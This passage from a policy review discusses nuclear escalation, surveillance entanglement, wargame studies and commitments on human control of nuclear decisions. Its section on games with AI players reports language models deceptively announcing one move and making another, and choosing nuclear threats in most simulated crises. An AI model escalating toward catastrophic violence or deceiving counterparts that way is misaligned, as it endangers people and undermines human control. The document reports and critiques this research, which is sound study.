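The policy teams' interest in manned aircraft also has some support. A wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, suggested that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, according to DefenceTalk's *Future of War*. Together, the two studies suggest that a crew may make the adversary less likely to shoot, but that the American response is likely to be much harsher if the adversary shoots anyway.

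### Hacking nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, run partly in 2019. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit (a way to hack the rival's NC3 and stop it launching nuclear weapons), a vulnerability (the rival could do the same to them), both, or neither.

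The game had two stages. In the first, the rival took over a disputed region and threatened to use any means to keep it. In the second, it invaded the players' country and mobilised its nuclear forces. No team used nuclear weapons in the first stage. In the second, 21 percent of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 percent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit used them.

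These percentages represent only nine teams, so the exact figures are uncertain. But all nine had an exploit, which would be somewhat unlikely by chance. The exploit also seems to have encouraged conventional attacks. In the second stage, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Nineteen of them combined the exploit with attacks by other means, and only four planned such attacks without it.

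Contrary to the "use it or lose it" argument, vulnerable teams did not rush to fire first. Many held back because they doubted their own weapons would work. Some gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch or proposed automating retaliation. These measures might protect a deterrent from hackers, but they also make an accidental launch more likely.

Players in Schneider and colleagues' game were much more willing to hack nuclear command than those in the CSIS sessions on China. Among teams with only an exploit, 45 percent used it in the first stage and 82 percent in the second. The set-up explains part of the gap between the studies, because Schneider and colleagues told players that the exploit would probably work, while the CSIS technologists had to persuade a sceptical committee. The rise between stages is more informative because the two states remained equally strong throughout,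 so a worsening crisis was enough to make players bolder. It could also have made players bolder in the CSIS sessions on Korea, whatever they thought of North Korea's strength.

Many of the players who attacked NC3 with an exploit liked it because they thought it less visible and therefore less escalatory. The CSIS players had made much the same argument for underwater vehicles. The comparison is imperfect because the players using the exploit were attacking NC3, not just spying on it.

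Schneider (2026) has since argued, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, that the structure of a network also matters, because a highly centralised one is a more tempting target. In this account, the most dangerous attacks exploit leaders' trust in their data. Such an attack could make good surveillance a source of false confidence.

### Not knowing about the other side's AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by CSIS's Futures Lab, partly tested the 2019 worry about missing information. In early 2023, the lab had 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience play out a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group knew how much the rival's military and government used AI, and the other did not. The rival's moves followed a script that became more aggressive over three rounds, ending with large conventional strikes and a threat to use nuclear weapons.

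The two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. But in the last round, the group that didn't know about its rival's AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response, while the group that knew preferred limited strikes that left a way out. This fits the idea that ignorance can make a crisis worse, although the missing information was about the rival's AI rather than its missiles or plans.

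Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty could also restrain people. The effect may depend on what people are unsure of. Someone who doubts their own weapons has a reason to wait, while someone who doesn't understand the enemy may decide to hit harder to be safe. Two experiments with different scenarios can't settle this, but they suggest that more information isn't always safer.

Players in both of the Futures Lab's groups wanted more surveillance and judged it worth the risk of escalation, though some worried that the rival's automated warning systems would misread it. The players seem bolder than the policy teams of 2019, but they were choosing extra surveillance from a menu of 24 responses, which is easier than sending a specific drone towards a specific border.

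The Futures Lab also concluded that AI does not pose risks on its own, which goes too far. With 29 players in two groups, the study could detect only large effects, so the groups' similar estimates of nuclear risk may just mean the study was too small to find a difference. The players also estimated the risk themselves, without seeing whether a real opponent would have used nuclear weapons.

### Games with AI players

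Some newer studies use AI models as the players. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that a model could announce one thing and do another, and could remember when its opponent had surprised it. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer systems have since overtaken. The 95 percent figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) includes threats of nuclear strikes, so it doesn't mean that the models launched weapons in 95 percent of games.

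Another game gave the opposite impression. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis, played in December 2023, in which human players were proactive and sometimes aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more defensive. The models, scenarios and AI's role all differed, so these results don't support a general claim that AI is more warlike than people. League and Dawson, who also ran a game with AI players, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

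Games between AI models are also a poor substitute for the CSIS exercises. A critique in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that they offer little understanding of a nuclear conflict that humans control. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case (a documented argument that the use is safe). Matlin would use such games to look for faults in the models.

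AI could play the adversary missing from these exercises. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI playing Russia over five turns. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then assessed whether its behaviour was plausible. An AI adversary can react to the human players' moves, but even plausible behaviour may differ from what Russia would actually do.

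None of these studies tests the use of AI that the CSIS policy teams voted on, which was to help people interpret a nuclear crisis. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, proposes controlled wargames, repeated dozens or even hundreds of times, in which human players face such a crisis with or without AI advice. Letting only some players practise with the software beforehand could also test the guardrail from 2019.

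## What the report recommended and what followed

Younis and colleagues drew four conclusions from their research and exercises. First, the United States should rethink the value of information dominance against a nuclear-armed state, and whether such dominance is achievable. Second, nuclear and conventional surveillance will remain mixed. Third, surveillance shapes a crisis as well as informing leaders about it, so even a decision about where a drone may fly has strategic meaning. Fourth, high stakes and unfamiliar technology make biased decisions more likely.

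Younis and colleagues add that leaders make many critical choices early in a crisis, when they know least and have few good ways to judge a tool's risks. Most of the report's recommendations are therefore steps to take in peacetime.

### Preparing before a crisis

"Under the Nuclear Shadow" recommends that policymakers get to know surveillance tools through training, simulations and everyday use. The exercises had shown that technologists trusted the tools but policy teams often didn't, a gap better closed before any crisis over Taiwan.

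Training takes time that senior officials may be unwilling to give. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, explains why in a report for the Carnegie Endowment (2020). He gives five reasons why governments in peacetime discount the risk of inadvertent escalation, meaning escalation that nobody intended:

- It has never led to nuclear use, so no example comes to mind.
- People tend to round small probabilities down to zero.
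- Nobody can put a credible price on nuclear war, so cost-benefit analyses tend to leave it out.
- Efforts to reduce the risk have few powerful sponsors.
- A rival's weapons tests are visible, while escalation risks are easy to overlook until a war starts.

Acton was writing about weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, but the reasons apply just as well to surveillance.

Familiarity could also lead officials to underestimate the danger. Younis and colleagues expect routine use to make a tool seem less escalatory, which helps if officials were exaggerating the risk. But an official who has approved fifty uneventful flights may think of the next one as routine, even in a week when North Korea expects an attack.

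In experiments in July 2021, US Northern Command combined a global network of sensors with AI and cloud computing, according to *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence*, a later CSIS paper by Hersman and Younis. Northern Command's commander hoped to forecast an adversary's moves and gain time to decide. Such experiments mainly train military commanders, whereas the officials who hesitated in the CSIS exercises were playing the president's advisers.

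### Planning conventional and nuclear operations together

Nuclear and conventional forces may use the same satellites, but different people plan their operations. A conventional planner may see a Russian radar as a way to guide missiles, while a nuclear specialist sees it as equipment Moscow uses to detect a nuclear attack. Younis and colleagues want the two groups to plan together, using scenarios that start early in a crisis.

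Someone would need the authority to change a war plan. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton 2018) suggests the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, who already reviews such plans. Acton's Carnegie report also proposes a formal check, similar to the military's existing legal reviews. Before a strike involving weapons that could be nuclear or conventional, a team would assess the risk of escalation. If the weapons were the target, intelligence analysts would also state how sure they were about what those weapons carried. A similar check could cover surveillance flights.

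Joint planning would reveal some hard choices but not settle them. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and would rely on reinforcements. To give them time to arrive, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems. Stationing more troops in the region would reduce the need for those strikes, but Russia would find that provocative too.

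In 2021 the Pentagon was developing "integrated deterrence" as its overarching strategic concept. Hersman and Younis warned that integration wouldn't be enough, because conventional planners talk about superiority and dominance while nuclear planners talk about stability and ambiguity. The United States has continued to use conventional and nuclear forces together. In *Paint the B-52s Brightly*, Parthemore and Dill (2024) describe a naval exercise in summer 2024 in which a nuclear-capable B-2 bomber hit a ship with a conventional bomb. They approve because the United States clearly announced it as an exercise. But the exercise doesn't show that planners have considered how an enemy would interpret such a mission in a war.

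### Talking to allies and adversaries

American officials have little evidence about how China or North Korea would interpret a particular surveillance tool. Younis and colleagues think this is why officials rely on clear boundaries such as borders, which may reflect Western assumptions. "Under the Nuclear Shadow" recommends discussing surveillance and warning with potential adversaries. It also recommends separate talks with allies about which secret tools to reveal to them and what rules apply when allies watch each other.

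Hersman and Younis later suggested that rivals could agree to leave some warning systems alone and to limit risky surveillance of each other's nuclear forces. Acton proposed a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, to protect the most important warning and communications satellites. He also suggested a norm against cyber interference with command systems, but admitted that both ideas would be hard to define and put into practice.

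China and Russia may see little to discuss. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, report that people in both countries generally don't regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a list of sensors that a rival must not attack also reveals which ones matter most.

The United States and China held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), Hersman thought it "nearly unavoidable" that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, would end in 2021. The two countries extended it instead, and it expired in February 2026.

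### Using surveillance openly

"Under the Nuclear Shadow" also recommends tools that the United States can use openly when useful. In a crisis, a president may want an adversary to know it is being watched, or may need to show allies the evidence. Using the tools openly would require procedures for admitting that a drone is American, releasing images quickly, and sharing findings without revealing too much about how the United States got them.

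Disclosure can ruin a source, and it works only if people believe what they see. Hersman expects forged audio and video to make people harder to convince. She cites a King's College London study that found the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik spread 138 contradictory narratives in four weeks about the 2018 attempt to kill Sergei Skripal in Britain.

The United States tried disclosure on a large scale before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It publicly described Russia's military build-up and warned that an invasion was coming. This did not prevent the invasion, but the warning was right, which probably made later American disclosures more credible.

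### Can nuclear and conventional systems be separated?

Younis and colleagues argue that separating nuclear and conventional systems can't be the main way to prevent confusion between them. The same sensors and software fit on many platforms, and nuclear and conventional forces already depend on each other's equipment. In 2021 Hersman and Younis went further, saying they saw "no realistic path" to separation in warning and surveillance.

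Acton is more hopeful about what better design could achieve. He criticizes the United States for relying on a few very capable systems for both purposes, even though conventional weapons increasingly threaten them.

Besides risking a false alarm, an attack on those systems could make American leaders fear that they would soon lose any chance of limiting the damage from a nuclear war. American strategy aims to limit that damage by destroying some enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others, and both tasks depend on good sensors. If China started destroying those sensors in a conventional war, that fear might lead American leaders to escalate even if they did not expect an imminent nuclear attack.

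One alternative is to build some systems only for nuclear missions. An enemy fighting a conventional war would then gain little by attacking them, but one that wanted to disrupt nuclear command would know which systems to attack.

Another approach is to use many cheaper satellites, so that losing a few matters less. In *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), Hays and Mineiro quote General Chance Saltzman, head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. But if those satellites also carried communications for conventional forces, an enemy could hardly fight in space without attacking part of the nuclear system.

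Acton doesn't claim to know which design is best. He wants the Pentagon to weigh the risk of escalation when it buys equipment, and he accepts that states are unlikely to give up existing weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Neither he nor the CSIS team expects complete separation. They differ mainly on how much danger better design could remove.

Other governments have reasons to keep nuclear and conventional systems mixed. Acton and colleagues think separating them would cost Russia too much. China may believe that mixing them deters American attacks on its conventional forces, and its missile force might find separation hard to organise.

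An Atlantic Council issue brief argues that mixed systems can be good for deterrence because aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons leave an attacker unsure how many nuclear targets there are. But this ambiguity deters an attack partly by raising the risk that the attack would lead to nuclear war. The brief also points out that states have attacked such systems without causing a nuclear war, though Acton considers the record too short to be reassuring.

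Parthemore and Dill would avoid mixing nuclear and conventional systems wherever possible and make the remaining differences visible. Cold War treaties include some inexpensive ways to do this. Under one treaty, the Soviet Union could keep building missile launchers if they had a different number of axles from the banned type. This works for weapons that come in separate nuclear and conventional versions, but not for a satellite that serves both purposes.

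The United States has separated the nuclear and conventional functions of some of its satellites. According to *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (2023), the Air Force made these decisions between 2017 and 2019, before CSIS published its study, and they resulted more from acquisition reform and bureaucratic pressures than from a deliberate strategy.

The Space Force is still developing new nuclear command satellites. In July 2025 it chose Boeing to build up to four of them under a $2.4 billion contract, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In July 2026 it announced a $287 million award for mission-planning software. Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award* describes the system as a way to connect national leaders and strategic forces.

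Hersman and Younis wrote that the mixing of systems might be largely irreversible. Separation seems more practical for communications than they suggested, because a government can build one network for nuclear orders and another for everything else. Their claim is more convincing for sensors, since a sensor that tracks hypersonic missiles will detect them whatever warheads they carry.

### Wormhole escalation

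Hersman's idea of "wormhole escalation" extends the CSIS study beyond surveillance. She argues that a crisis could jump suddenly from low-level conflict to a strategic confrontation, rather than climb the step-by-step ladder that strategists often picture. Mixed nuclear and conventional systems could cause such a jump, as could small nuclear states that pull larger ones into their conflicts. Disinformation could also cause one by turning the public against its leaders or undermining trust in nuclear command without anyone hacking it. Her example of disinformation is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when the two sides disagreed about whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. But that confusion may have helped end the crisis by letting both claim victory, so it is better evidence that facts can be hard to establish than that escalation can be sudden.

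### Could constant surveillance prevent a war?

In *The Adversary Gets a Vote*, a paper CSIS published on 29 October 2021, Hersman and Younis warn that seeking information dominance could cause an arms race. If American sensors get better at finding hidden nuclear weapons, Russia and China may build more weapons, make them harder to detect or prepare to attack the sensors.

The paper cites China's new missile silos and Russia's hypersonic weapons as signs that this is already happening. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effect of surveillance from other causes. Hersman and Younis also blame American missile defences. When Vladimir Putin explained Russia's new weapons in 2018, he cited the US withdrawal from a treaty limiting such defences.

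In *Deterrence by Detection*, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) argue for more surveillance. They worry that China or Russia could seize a neighbour's territory before the United States had time to respond. They reason that governments are less likely to try this if they know someone is always watching and can publish the evidence.

"Deterrence by Detection," a 2020 report from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, proposes using 92 long-endurance drones, half in the Western Pacific and half in Europe. The drones would not be stealthy, because the adversary is supposed to see them. They would do most of their work before a war, so they wouldn't need to survive in one. They also wouldn't need to detect everything, as long as an aggressor doubted that it could achieve surprise. An attack on the drones would itself be evidence of aggressive intent.

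Mahnken and colleagues estimated the operating cost at about $1.4 billion a year, which the Pentagon would spend anyway if it kept the aircraft flying. But 18 of the 92 aircraft were Global Hawks, and the Air Force has since retired much of its Global Hawk fleet. In 2021, Mahnken, Sharp and colleagues published a follow-up, *Implementing Deterrence by Detection*, on how to put the idea into practice in the Indo-Pacific.

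Hersman and Younis reply that the drones might observe nuclear forces, even by accident, and make an adversary fear for its arsenal. The adversary might also attack the drones, evade them or ignore them. General Atomics, which makes some of the drones in the plan, helped fund their paper, so this criticism did not obviously benefit its sponsor.

Emily Harding of CSIS raised a different objection in December 2021, arguing that the United States lacked both the technical capability and a credible will to respond. Russia's invasion of Ukraine two months later supported her point about will. The United States had detected and publicised the Russian build-up, but President Biden had ruled out sending troops to fight. Mahnken and colleagues could fairly answer that their plan assumes a military response and that detection gives forces time to prepare one.

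The report's historical examples are also weaker than they look. It cites American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, footage of Iranian ships laying mines in 1987 and footage that the US government released after attacks on tankers in 2019. In each case the adversary had already acted, so the examples show that surveillance can justify a response, but not that it can prevent the original act.

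Choosing drone routes carefully could settle part of this dispute. A drone used to watch for an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait does not need to search for missiles deep inside China. The problem is harder to avoid in the South China Sea, another area in the plan, because China bases nuclear-armed submarines on Hainan, at the sea's northern edge. A drone sent to watch for a move against a disputed island might also detect those submarines leaving port, and China could not easily tell which it was sent to find.

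### AI and human control

Governments have made some commitments about AI and nuclear weapons, mostly about who decides to use the weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A defence law that Congress passed the next month makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

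The agreement with Xi is the closest of these to the talks that Younis and colleagues recommended, because it involved a potential adversary. But it covers only the decision itself, so a government could keep the promise while letting AI choose which warnings its leaders see and how urgent they look. The 2022 commitment goes further because the word "informing" covers the information leaders receive. Still, it doesn't specify how thoroughly a person must check that information, and an analyst with two minutes to review an AI warning might do little more than pass it on.
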